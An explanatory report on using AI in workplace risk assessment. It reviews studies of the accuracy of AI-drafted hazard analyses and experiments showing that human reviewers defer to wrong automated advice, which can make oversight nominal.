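# Human oversight of AI in occupational risk management: when it works and when it becomes nominal

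## How workplace risks are assessed, and where AI and the human reviewer come in

Occupational risk assessment means identifying what could harm workers, judging how likely and how severe the harm is, and choosing measures against it. Employers have long done this by walking around the site, talking to people and filling in a form. In the last few years, many have started using artificial intelligence to draft the form, monitor camera feeds for people standing too close to machines, or score jobs for injury risk. In some workplaces, it also assigns work. Employers who use these tools usually say that a person remains in charge, but whether that person can still find and correct an error depends a good deal on what a risk assessment involves.

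### Hazard, risk and control at a loading bay

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as anything that may cause harm. Its guidance, *Steps needed to manage risk*, bases the level of risk on how likely it is that someone gets hurt and how serious the injury could be. Engineers use nearly the same definition. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) uses an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to the paper, the risk at a workplace depends largely on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm.

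HSE's *Loading-bay* case illustrates these terms. A machine-parts manufacturer based in an old office complex took over a newer warehouse next door. Trucks reversed from the main road to the warehouse's loading bays, over ground that staff often crossed on foot to reach the offices. At a quarter to eight one wet February morning, a warehouseman set out for the personnel office. He waved to the driver of a reversing truck, assumed the driver had seen him, and kept walking. The truck crushed him, and he died in hospital. The company was fined £124,000.

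An assessment of that yard would start by finding the hazards. HSE tells employers to look at how people actually work, review accident and ill-health records, and remember non-routine jobs such as maintenance and cleaning. For vehicles, HSE's *Risk assessment* guidance suggests asking gate staff who enters the site, asking the stores department which firms deliver and when, and identifying tasks that happen rarely or at quiet times. HSENI, the Northern Ireland regulator, lists questions for such places in *Loading areas*, including what drivers can see and who needs to be in the area at all. Asking that last question might have saved the warehouseman. His errand had nothing to do with loading, so a written loading procedure would probably not have mentioned it.

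The next step is to judge the risk. Exposure was high because people crossed often. The hazardous event was a truck reversing while someone stood behind it, which was bound to happen eventually on this site. The chance of avoiding harm was low because it was raining and drivers see little of what is behind them when reversing. Severity was high because a reversing truck can kill someone.

The choice of measures follows a ranking that safety professionals call the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US government's institute for occupational safety research, gives five levels, from most to least effective. Applied to the yard, they look like this:

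1. Elimination removes the hazard. After the accident the company demolished an unused building and laid out a one-way system, so trucks no longer reverse where people cross.
2. Substitution replaces something dangerous with something less so, for example long articulated trucks with smaller vehicles that give the driver a better view.
3. Engineering controls put something physical between people and the hazard. The company built barriers that force walkers onto a single crossing, well away from the bays.
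4. Administrative controls change how people behave, through speed limits, training, or a banksman (a trained assistant who guides reversing vehicles).
5. Personal protective equipment, here a high-visibility vest, comes last.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on somebody paying attention. A vest helps only if the driver looks, whereas the one-way system works regardless. Cost also matters. HSE mentions that a footbridge between the two buildings might have been more expensive, and British law requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of controlling it.

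Last, the employer records the findings (in Britain, any employer with five or more staff must) and reviews them when people, processes or equipment change, or after a near miss. HSE's *Example risk assessment for a warehouse* lists a person responsible and a due date for each further action. One action, a separate pedestrian entrance with a barrier rail, was due on 7 November 2019 and finished on 5 November. HSE warns employers not to rely purely on paperwork, since the aim is to control the risk in practice.

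### Who takes part

The employer is responsible for the risk assessment and can do it personally or appoint a competent person to help. In larger firms, this person is usually a safety professional trained in assessing and controlling risks at work, such as a safety engineer or an industrial hygienist (a specialist in exposures like dust, noise and chemicals). An occupational physician, a doctor who deals with the effects of work on health, may contribute findings from medical checks about exposures and about people who need extra protection. Many small firms have neither a safety professional nor an occupational physician.

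In HSE's example warehouse, which had twelve staff, the manager carried out the risk assessment. She or he walked the building, discussed the issues with the union safety representative, drew on the supervisors' detailed knowledge of the jobs, and read the accident book. Everyone on the staff then got a copy of the assessment. In HSE's *Example risk assessment for cold storage warehousing*, the assessor also asked the two first-aiders whether their health questionnaires had turned up anything new, and discussed how to explain the risks to two workers who spoke little English. In both cases, most of the information came from what people knew and had not been written down before the assessor asked.

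The warehouse example includes a warning from 2019 that a company that copies it and adds its own name would neither satisfy the law nor protect its employees. The warning predates chatbots that can write risk assessments, but it applies equally well to a draft that AI produces in seconds.

### Four uses of AI

The tools now on sale do quite different jobs, and they leave quite different jobs to the person beside them.

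| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assessments and procedures | A description of the task, sometimes past incidents or regulations | A document with hazards, ratings and controls | Compare it with the real site, correct it, approve it |
| Detecting hazards by camera or wearable sensor | Video, or data on movement and surroundings | An alert, or a record of unsafe events | Judge whether the alert is real and act in time |
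| Predicting injury risk | Reports of incidents and near misses, inspection results | A score, a trend or a flag on a job or report | Decide where to inspect and what to change |
| AI-based worker management | Data on workers' output, location or behaviour | Tasks, schedules, pace targets, evaluations | Question or override the instruction, where the system permits it |

The software vendor Salus Safety has published an example of AI drafting, *Write a risk assessment for loading / unloading plant*. The title is the whole request ("plant" means heavy machinery here). For each hazard, the answer gives the consequences, the people affected, an initial rating, the controls and a residual rating, meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For instance, it rates handling chains and slings by hand as "likely" to cause harm of "moderate" severity, which combine into a "high" risk.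 The first control listed is to eliminate the handling by using forklifts or lifting beams, in keeping with the hierarchy of controls. The document looks like a competent, finished assessment, but the request didn't describe any particular yard, so the "likely" rating can't be based on how often people handle chains there, which only someone who knows the yard can supply.

Drafting with AI is popular because it saves time, and members of the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) report significant savings on safety reports, policies and training materials. Vendors are also offering it to workers who are not safety specialists. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*, Matt Airhart, chief executive of the software company VelocityEHS, describes a tool that coaches these workers on hazards and controls as they complete a job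 safety analysis (a step-by-step assessment of one task). Airhart says of the company's products, "We don't make decisions." Even if that is true, the decision falls to someone with less training than the person who used to make it, unless a specialist checks the result.

Detection requires a much faster response. At the loading bay, a camera system might sound an alarm when a pedestrian steps behind a moving truck, and somebody has to react within a second or two. With wearables, workers may also be reluctant to accept the devices. A safety professional quoted in ASSP's *Making safety communication understandable* handed out devices that log motion under a number such as "user 1234" instead of a name, but the workers' first question was still "Is this recording me?"

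Some AI tools use past records to predict where the next serious injury may happen. VelocityEHS sells one that flags potential serious injuries and fatalities. Airhart says that more than 80% of the company's users adopted it within about six months and that it works, but gives no injury figures. Predictive uses are newer than clerical ones. Phil Molé writes on the VelocityEHS blog that many respondents to the company's survey report using AI for data cleaning, compliance reports, and summaries of incidents and regulations. He describes predictive trend analysis and ergonomic assessment as emerging uses.

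AI-based worker management is software that uses data on workers to allocate, pace, monitor or evaluate their work, with or without a manager's decision. It belongs here because it affects safety, even when safety is not its purpose. *Artificial intelligence for worker management*, from the EU's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), covers its risks and opportunities and argues for "prevention through design", which means dealing with hazards while building the system. The US public health agency CDC, NIOSH's parent body, cites algorithmic management and industrial robots as examples of the hazards that AI can bring to work. A bad instruction can create a new danger, for example by setting the loading rate so high that people start taking the short way across the yard, whereas a bad draft or a missed alert leaves an existing danger in place.

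### The person in charge

"Human oversight" covers more than one arrangement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or change the system's output before it takes effect. The standard case is a drafted assessment that a manager has to sign. With a human on the loop, the system acts or raises alerts by itself while a person watches and can step in, such as a supervisor monitoring camera alerts. Some designs mix the two. Steimers and Schneider describe systems that calculate how uncertain their own prediction is and ask a human to verify it when the uncertainty is high. They note that if the system controls a robot arm working next to people, the arm first has to move into a safe state, because someone could be hurt before the human responds.

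Neither label is much of a guide to the quality of the oversight. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge, information, time and authority to detect a wrong output and change the result. It is nominal when it exists on paper but would rarely change a wrong output. Suppose an AI draft for the loading bay recommends a banksman, a speed limit and vests, but omits the people who cross the yard to reach the personnel office. A manager who reads it at a desk, with eleven more to approve before lunch, will very likely sign it, while one who stands in the yard at a quarter to eight will see people crossing. But if that manager has no budget for barriers and no power to stop the deliveries, the oversight is still incomplete.

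Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* describes a safety professional who used AI to research how to protect chemical reactors against overpressure. The professional asked for data on rupture disks, thin membranes that burst at a set pressure, but the system returned data on pressure relief valves, a different device. With decades of experience, the professional saw the error at once, and worries that less experienced colleagues would not. This is one anecdote, but catching the error took knowledge of process engineering and no computer science. CDC describes a much harder task, independently verifying that an AI system is safe before a workplace uses it, and considers the necessary technical skills a heavy burden for employers, workers and safety practitioners. A firm can have people who are good at spotting a wrong answer about valves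 but nobody who could determine how often the system gives one.

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, like the footpath that the draft left out. A commission error is following the system's advice when it is wrong, as a novice might have done with the relief valves.

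### How common the tools are in 2026

Three American surveys from 2026 give figures, all of which should be read with some care. Their titles and questions use EHS to mean environment, health and safety.

*The Safety Shift* (2026), published by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, reports an online survey of 1,053 people in the United States, conducted in February and March. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software under the name Enablon, and the National Safety Council is a nonprofit. Of the respondents, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, 16% pilots or exploration, and only 2% no use. The middle answer is broad and could cover both a firm with AI on every forklift and one that only uses a chatbot to edit its monthly report. The respondents were senior staff, managers and a few IT specialists, with no frontline workers. *AI in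 Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (2026), published by Occupational Health & Safety, reports a follow-up analysis of the same survey that found wide differences between industries.

ASSP surveyed nearly 1,000 professionals between 6 July and 2 August. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026), 86% placed their organisations in an "exploratory" or a "transformative" phase. The exploratory phase includes discovering and piloting AI, and EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026) explains that it covers companies still researching the technology. The share that uses AI routinely must therefore be lower than 86%. About two-thirds of the 86% had started within the past two years. Among the obstacles respondents named, 59% cited the lack of a clear owner, champion or organisational priority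 for AI, which bears directly on oversight.

VelocityEHS (2026), a vendor, surveyed 1,008 safety professionals in March and found that 70% trust AI-generated insights to inform their decisions. "Inform" is loose enough that someone who treats an AI draft as a starting point and someone who signs it unread could both agree. Only 34% reported a measurable return on their AI investments, which Airhart attributes to how recently most firms adopted the tools. Molé writes that doubt about AI's accuracy is the main barrier for professionals who do not use it.

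Trust in AI evidently goes together with worry about it. In the Wolters Kluwer and National Safety Council survey, 90% of respondents had at least one concern about AI, and the most common, at 51%, was overreliance on it in place of human judgment. The National Safety Council's press release, *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026), puts concern about overreliance at 65%, but in the full report that is the figure for the organisations least ready for AI.

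The same report found that only half of the organisations had digitalised their hazard identification and risk assessments. Fewer had digitalised observations of how people behave on the job (36%) or permits to work (30%), the formal authorisations for dangerous tasks. Software that learns from a firm's records will therefore often have the least data on the work closest to the hazard. The report also found that 44% of respondents planned to use automation or AI to help make up for retiring safety staff, and that respondents as a group rated AI and data skills above field experience as something junior professionals will need. The retiring staff are presumably the most likely to notice a technical error such as confusing a relief valve with a rupture disk.

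## What AI-written risk assessments get right and what they leave out

The difficulty of the reviewer's job depends on which mistakes the AI makes. *Application of large language models as decision support tools* (Vella, Senia and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at these mistakes in occupational safety. It compares an AI tool with the occupational physician at the Italian site of a multinational construction and facilities company, where about 200 people design, build and maintain electrical networks. The physician had more than 20 years of experience and had looked after the company's workers for over three years. The tool was Perplexity Pro in "Deep Research" mode, a commercial product that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

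The tool and the physician both reviewed the firm's existing risk assessment, listed the hazards and medical checks for eight job groups, and decided whether each of 134 workers, all men, was fit for his job.

### What the tool caught and what it missed

The tool did well on the firm's own document. It rated three of 12 checklist items compliant, five partly compliant and four non-compliant. It found that the firm often relied on protective equipment where a collective measure such as ventilation would have been better, contrary to the hierarchy of controls. It also found no noise or vibration measurements, no plan for regular updates, and no record that anyone had consulted the workers. Vella and colleagues report full agreement between the tool and the physician on this part. The tool needed only the document to produce this list, which a safety manager could use straight away.

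On the hazards of each job, agreement averaged 93%. The gaps were as follows.

| Job group | Workers | Agreement on hazards | Hazards the AI missed | Medical checks the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 43 | 93% | Climate | Alcohol, tetanus |
| Heavy vehicle driver | 32 | 87.5% | Climate, third-party safety | Drugs, tetanus |
| Construction worker | 28 | 94% | Climate | Alcohol, tetanus |
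| Mechanic | 20 | 93% | Climate | Tetanus |
| Technical manager | 5 | 92% | Climate | Tetanus |
| Area manager or supervisor | 3 | 100% | None | None |
| Administrative employee | 2 | 100% | None | None |
| Warehouse worker | 1 | 86% | Third-party safety | Drugs |

"Climate" here means heat, cold and other conditions of the surrounding air, which the physician recorded under "physical agents". The tool listed physical agents for the warehouse job, so it had the category but did not apply it to the electricians and construction workers. Third-party safety refers to the danger that a vehicle operator poses to other people, the kind that killed the warehouseman at the loading bay.

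The percentages give the share of the physician's hazards that the tool also listed. The tool did not name any hazard that the physician had not listed, in any job group. The warehouse figure of 86% looks like a mistake, because missing one of about 22 hazards gives roughly 95%. Correcting it would raise the average only to 94%. The paper's summary of differences also leaves out the tetanus test for drivers, which is in the physician's list but not in the tool's.

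The medical checks matter more. Vella and colleagues conclude that the tool omitted nothing clinically relevant, and that the differences came from regulatory interpretation and the assessment of exposure in context. This is hard to reconcile with their results. The physician added alcohol tests because people worked more than two metres above the ground, and tetanus tests because of national rules and the exposures on site. Tetanus is a potentially fatal infection that enters through wounds, so whether a construction worker is immune to it is surely a clinical question. The claim is easier to defend for alcohol and drug tests, which mainly prevent accidents and which a doctor might call legal requirements rather than clinical ones. Whether a test is called legal or clinical makes little difference to the workers. Judging by the size of the job groups, a firm that had adopted the tool's protocol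 would have skipped at least one check for 129 of the 134 men.

### How much the agreement proves

On fitness for work, the tool and the physician agreed about every single worker. Both judged 96 men fit, 27 fit with limitations (such as no work at height) and 11 fit with prescriptions, which here meant more frequent check-ups. Vella and colleagues express this as a Cohen's kappa of 1.00. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

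$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the tool and the physician had each kept their own proportions of judgments but assigned them at random. With these numbers $p_e$ is about 0.56. A tool that declared everyone fit would have agreed with the physician 72% of the time but had a kappa of zero, so the result doesn't come from most workers being fit.

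Perfect agreement on 134 medical judgments needs some explanation, and the files may provide it. The tool read health records from examinations that the physician had designed, so those records could include results from tests the tool would have left out. Nobody tested what would happen if a firm replaced its physician's protocol, so that the AI chose the checks and then judged workers on those checks alone. The records may also have contained some of the answers, though this is speculation. Everyone in the study had worked at the firm for at least three years, and the physician had been examining its staff for about as long. Vella and colleagues describe anonymising the records but do not mention removing earlier fitness judgments. If a file already recorded that someone should not work at height, the tool only had to repeat it.

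The reference standard was also weak. One physician supplied it after discussion with two colleagues who co-wrote the paper, and nobody measured how often independent physicians would have agreed with one another. If the physician and the tool overlooked the same hazard, that counted as agreement. The physician had also inspected the offices and the mobile construction sites, while the tool had only documents.

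The study is decent evidence that an LLM can read a safety file, find gaps in it and apply standard rules to it. It is much weaker evidence that an LLM can find hazards, because people who knew the site had already written most of them down.

### Writing a hazard analysis from scratch

Most of the evidence on harder tasks comes from engineering, where teams use formal methods to find out how a system could hurt someone. The best known is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the drawing of a chemical plant's pipes and vessels section by section, asking what would happen if the flow stopped, reversed, or rose too high. The team records each deviation in a worksheet row, along with its causes and consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendations. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence traces the method's wide use in the chemical industry to the Flixborough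 disaster, which killed 28 people, and stresses that the team needs substantial experience of the system.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave the same plant drawing and instructions to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. The worksheets from all four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios in them were semantically valid. A reviewer who checked only whether a worksheet looked like a proper HAZOP would therefore have passed all four.

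The safeguards in those worksheets relied heavily on procedures, which are among the weaker measures in the hierarchy of controls. The Italian firm's document had a similar weakness, which an AI tool flagged. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a firm can't assume that an AI tool that flags this weakness in a human-written document will avoid it in its own.

Another method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), identifies who or what controls a system and when their commands would be dangerous. At the loading bay, one such "unsafe control action" would be a banksman waving a truck back while someone is crossing behind it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

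Earlier results were similarly mixed. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst chat with ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in a simple system, and Siddique reports that 64% of the responses contained something useful. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to automatic emergency braking and an electricity system. They found that ChatGPT was too unreliable on its own but might outperform human experts in a carefully designed collaboration. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) still found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own.

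A lack of textbook knowledge doesn't explain these results well. In *Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (2024), GPT-4o correctly answered 84.6% of questions from safety certification exams. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests knowledge of laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. None of the models scored above 70% on identifying the hazards in the scenarios. Typical failures were hallucinating and prioritizing the wrong risks.

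All of these models are old by now, and their scores are best read as history. The kinds of error have lasted longer.

### Newer models

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and uses 3,000 real hazard analyses from the car industry. All concern the same malfunction, a car that accelerates when it should not, in different traffic situations. Under the industry's standard, engineers rate each situation for severity, exposure and controllability, meaning how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm. A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety level, from "QM" (ordinary quality management is enough) through A to D, the strictest.

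The models did poorly at this. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. It chose the right level 41.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues also wrote a handful of simple rules as a comparison. The rules for controllability are based only on whether the car has a driver and whether the other road user is within the safe distance, yet they beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. Disagreement among experts doesn't fully explain the low scores, since the two engineers who checked each reference answer agreed about 90% of the time before a senior colleague settled the rest.

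When the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, they wrongly rated 41.0% of cases at levels A to C as QM, up from 14.9%. A reviewer would then have a step-by-step argument for dismissing a real risk, which is probably harder to question than a rating alone.

Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard descriptions as plausible. They do read that way, and nearly all the set-ups scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But the best score for whether the chain of events fitted the particular situation was 0.200. The models tended to drop details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road running into a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote of a "straight urban road" and left out both the slope and the distance. The distance was in the description it received, but the slope does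 not appear in the version printed in the paper, so the model may not have been given it.

A common remedy for generic risk assessments is to give the AI more context, which should help and is well worth doing. But the models in this test had a structured description of the scene, including speeds, weather and positions, and still misjudged whether anyone could get out of the way. This judgement, called controllability, is similar to judging whether a worker can avoid harm in an ordinary workplace assessment. The evidence comes from cars, though, and nobody has run a test of this size on warehouses or building sites.

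The closest study from occupational safety, *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026), had three small models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) write 450 short programs for construction safety calculations, such as the clearance a worker needs below a fall-arrest line. The requests were also AI-generated and imitated a safety manager, a foreman and a worker. About 85% of the programs ran, and about 45% of those gave wrong results without any warning. The programs also contained made-up values for missing inputs more often when the request was informal, as when a worker asks for a fall-clearance calculator but forgets to give the lanyard length. Stronger models probably get more of the formulas right, but that doesn't help much if the lanyard length is made up.

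AI can now draft risk assessments very quickly. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Too few industrial studies were available to check the output against, so they relied on experts' opinions of the drafts. At two minutes a row, a person would need nearly seven hours to review the 200 rows.

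### Errors visible on the page and errors visible only on site

For the reviewer, the size of an error matters less than whether it is visible on the page. Anyone with the right training can spot some errors by reading the assessment. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists several that AI tools for hazard analysis commonly make, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist or does not apply, or writing a requirement too vague to test ("the system should be safe").

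Software can catch part of this. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording, overconfidence and unverified standards, and blocks PDF export until someone has fixed the errors or given a written reason for overriding them. It also creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This is a good defence against missed combinations. But the model draws up the list of controllers from a description of the system, and if the description leaves out the staff who cross the yard, they may never get a slot. The checks look for patterns in the text, so a false statement can pass if it is precise and well worded.

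Specialists catch more of the problems in AI-written risk assessments. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse how operators might fail during an accident at a nuclear plant, and sent the result to two experts in the method it was meant to follow. The accident scenarios, which the model had also written, were technically coherent, but in the analysis the experts found missing steps, terms from other methods, and a conclusion about "dominant failure modes" with no calculation behind it. They could find all of these problems by reading the analysis. Hildebrandt and Arigi also noticed that two pressure settings in the scenarios might not belong to the same plant design, which a reviewer could check only with data for the actual plant.

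The wording of a request can also cause omissions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models written radiology cases that combined a lung nodule with a life-threatening finding. When asked for everything significant, the models reported the dangerous finding practically every time. When the request was for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and the best of the four models did so in 53%. In a smaller trial, a separate AI check with open-ended instructions recovered every omitted finding. Shin tested radiology and driving, but "write a risk assessment for loading / unloading plant" is a narrow request too. Asking a second time what else could hurt someone takes very little effort, although the answer can only add hazards that are in the material or follow from general knowledge.

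Other errors are not visible in the document. *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes how the university's chemical engineering department asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of an experiment with hydrochloric acid, without giving further context. ChatGPT set the assessment in a "School Science Laboratory". That mistake was easy to spot because the location was written at the top. If the draft had left out the location, a reader could have mistaken the same school-level precautions for ones meant for a university.

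Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a law firm's note on legal risks, gives two hypothetical examples of errors that are hard for a reviewer to catch. In one, a system fails to flag a crane at a warehouse because cranes are unusual there. In the other, a model gives a task a low risk score because nobody has been hurt doing it, although the weather or the crew's experience has changed. The low score would be consistent with the records, so a reviewer who had nothing else would have no reason to object. Catching these errors takes someone who has seen the crane or knows the new crew, which is one reason workers' knowledge of the job matters so much.

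Siddique argues that more data will not close this gap, because people acquire operational experience and judgment by making predictions and seeing how they turn out, and documents cannot substitute for that. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it seems too strong when the missing information is a simple fact. The AI can include a crane in the assessment if somebody tells it that one is coming on Tuesday, but somebody has to know about the crane and realise that it matters.

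None of these studies counted how many of the AI's errors a reviewer could have found without visiting the workplace. The omissions in the Italian study give a rough idea. The tool listed falls from height for electricians and construction workers, so a reviewer who knew when the rules require alcohol tests could have added them using the tool's output alone. Such a reviewer could also have added the drug tests for drivers from the job title. The missing heat and cold hazards are harder to notice, because every hazard the tool listed for the electricians was also on the physician's list, and nothing in the tool's list looks odd. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know where the men work and in what conditions, and the physician had visited the sites.

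## Why people defer to automated advice: the experiments

In most experiments on automated advice, people have the information that contradicts the advice in front of them, which is an easier situation than when a hazard is visible only on site. They still miss much of that information. They also reject a lot of correct advice, and this second error gets less attention but can do as much harm.

### Gauges in plain view

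In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

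*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and four related studies, gives the error rates. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six on average, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it 65% of the time, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map.

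The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. A firm that counted only total errors would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would miss that more than half of the aided students' errors were on the 12 events that the aid got wrong.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their deference. Surveys that ask safety professionals whether they trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people do with an AI-written draft.

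Skitka's own explanation has more to do with effort and responsibility. "People like to take short cuts," she says in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), and people also tend to work less hard when they share a task, even if they share it with a computer. The simulator data fit this. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. (The report's text draws the opposite conclusion about that last group, but this doesn't seem to match the negative correlations in its table.)

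In a paper exercise, Skitka told 70 students that a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and how reliable each source was. On average the students showed no preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the students at the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and dismissed them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, also emphasises attention: people who have several things to do take their attention off the part that the machine covers. But the review also describes people who looked at the contradicting information and still followed the aid, so making somebody open the right page may not stop them from following wrong advice.

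Skitka also tested remedies familiar to safety departments, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they *must* verify the aid's directions or showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. There were only about 32 crews per type of training, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and so may have resembled a second signatory who is busy with other work.

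Trained pilots did no better in a related simulator study than students flying for course credit, who had little at stake. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Wrong advice and experienced people

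Radiologists are a reasonable stand-in for workplace inspectors because both look for small signs of danger among harmless detail. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

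When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average but included only five people, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

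The gap between 80% accuracy with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice is best understood as a measure of how far the suggestions swayed people. A radiologist who ignored them would have scored about the same on both sets, provided the images were equally hard. The gap doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, because nobody in the study rated the images without advice, and part of the gap is the benefit of correct suggestions. Experienced readers were swayed much less, but even the most experienced got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

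Eye-tracking gives some idea of why. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. The simulator results had suggested that people pay less attention in this way, and here it happened among people who read scans professionally.

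*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants with and without AI advice. They judged why patients could not breathe properly, and were right 73.0% of the time on their own. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, biased predictions in about one case out of five would cancel the benefit of the AI.

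Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a warning. Even with explanations, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of 2.3 points over showing no explanation was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps may help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the whole loss.

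Other results on explanations are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. A drafting tool gives explanations in sentences instead of coloured patches, so a safety professional can at least dispute them. These studies can't show whether that makes the professional more likely to catch an error.

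The experiment most like reviewing a written assessment comes from management consulting. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4, the best model of spring 2023, tended to give the wrong answer when it had only the files and instructions.

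| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training in its use | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Performance was an average of 19 percentage points lower with AI. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". They had an incentive to think for themselves, since their performance could affect their bonuses. The trained group did worse than the untrained one, but with about 120 people in each, the difference could be due to chance.

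Answers written with AI were more often wrong but were also rated more coherent, which is worrying for safety work because a more senior manager would have had less reason to question them. The task also resembles a risk assessment, since both involve comparing tidy records with what people on site say when asked. Current models might well solve this particular case, but errors would still occur in others.

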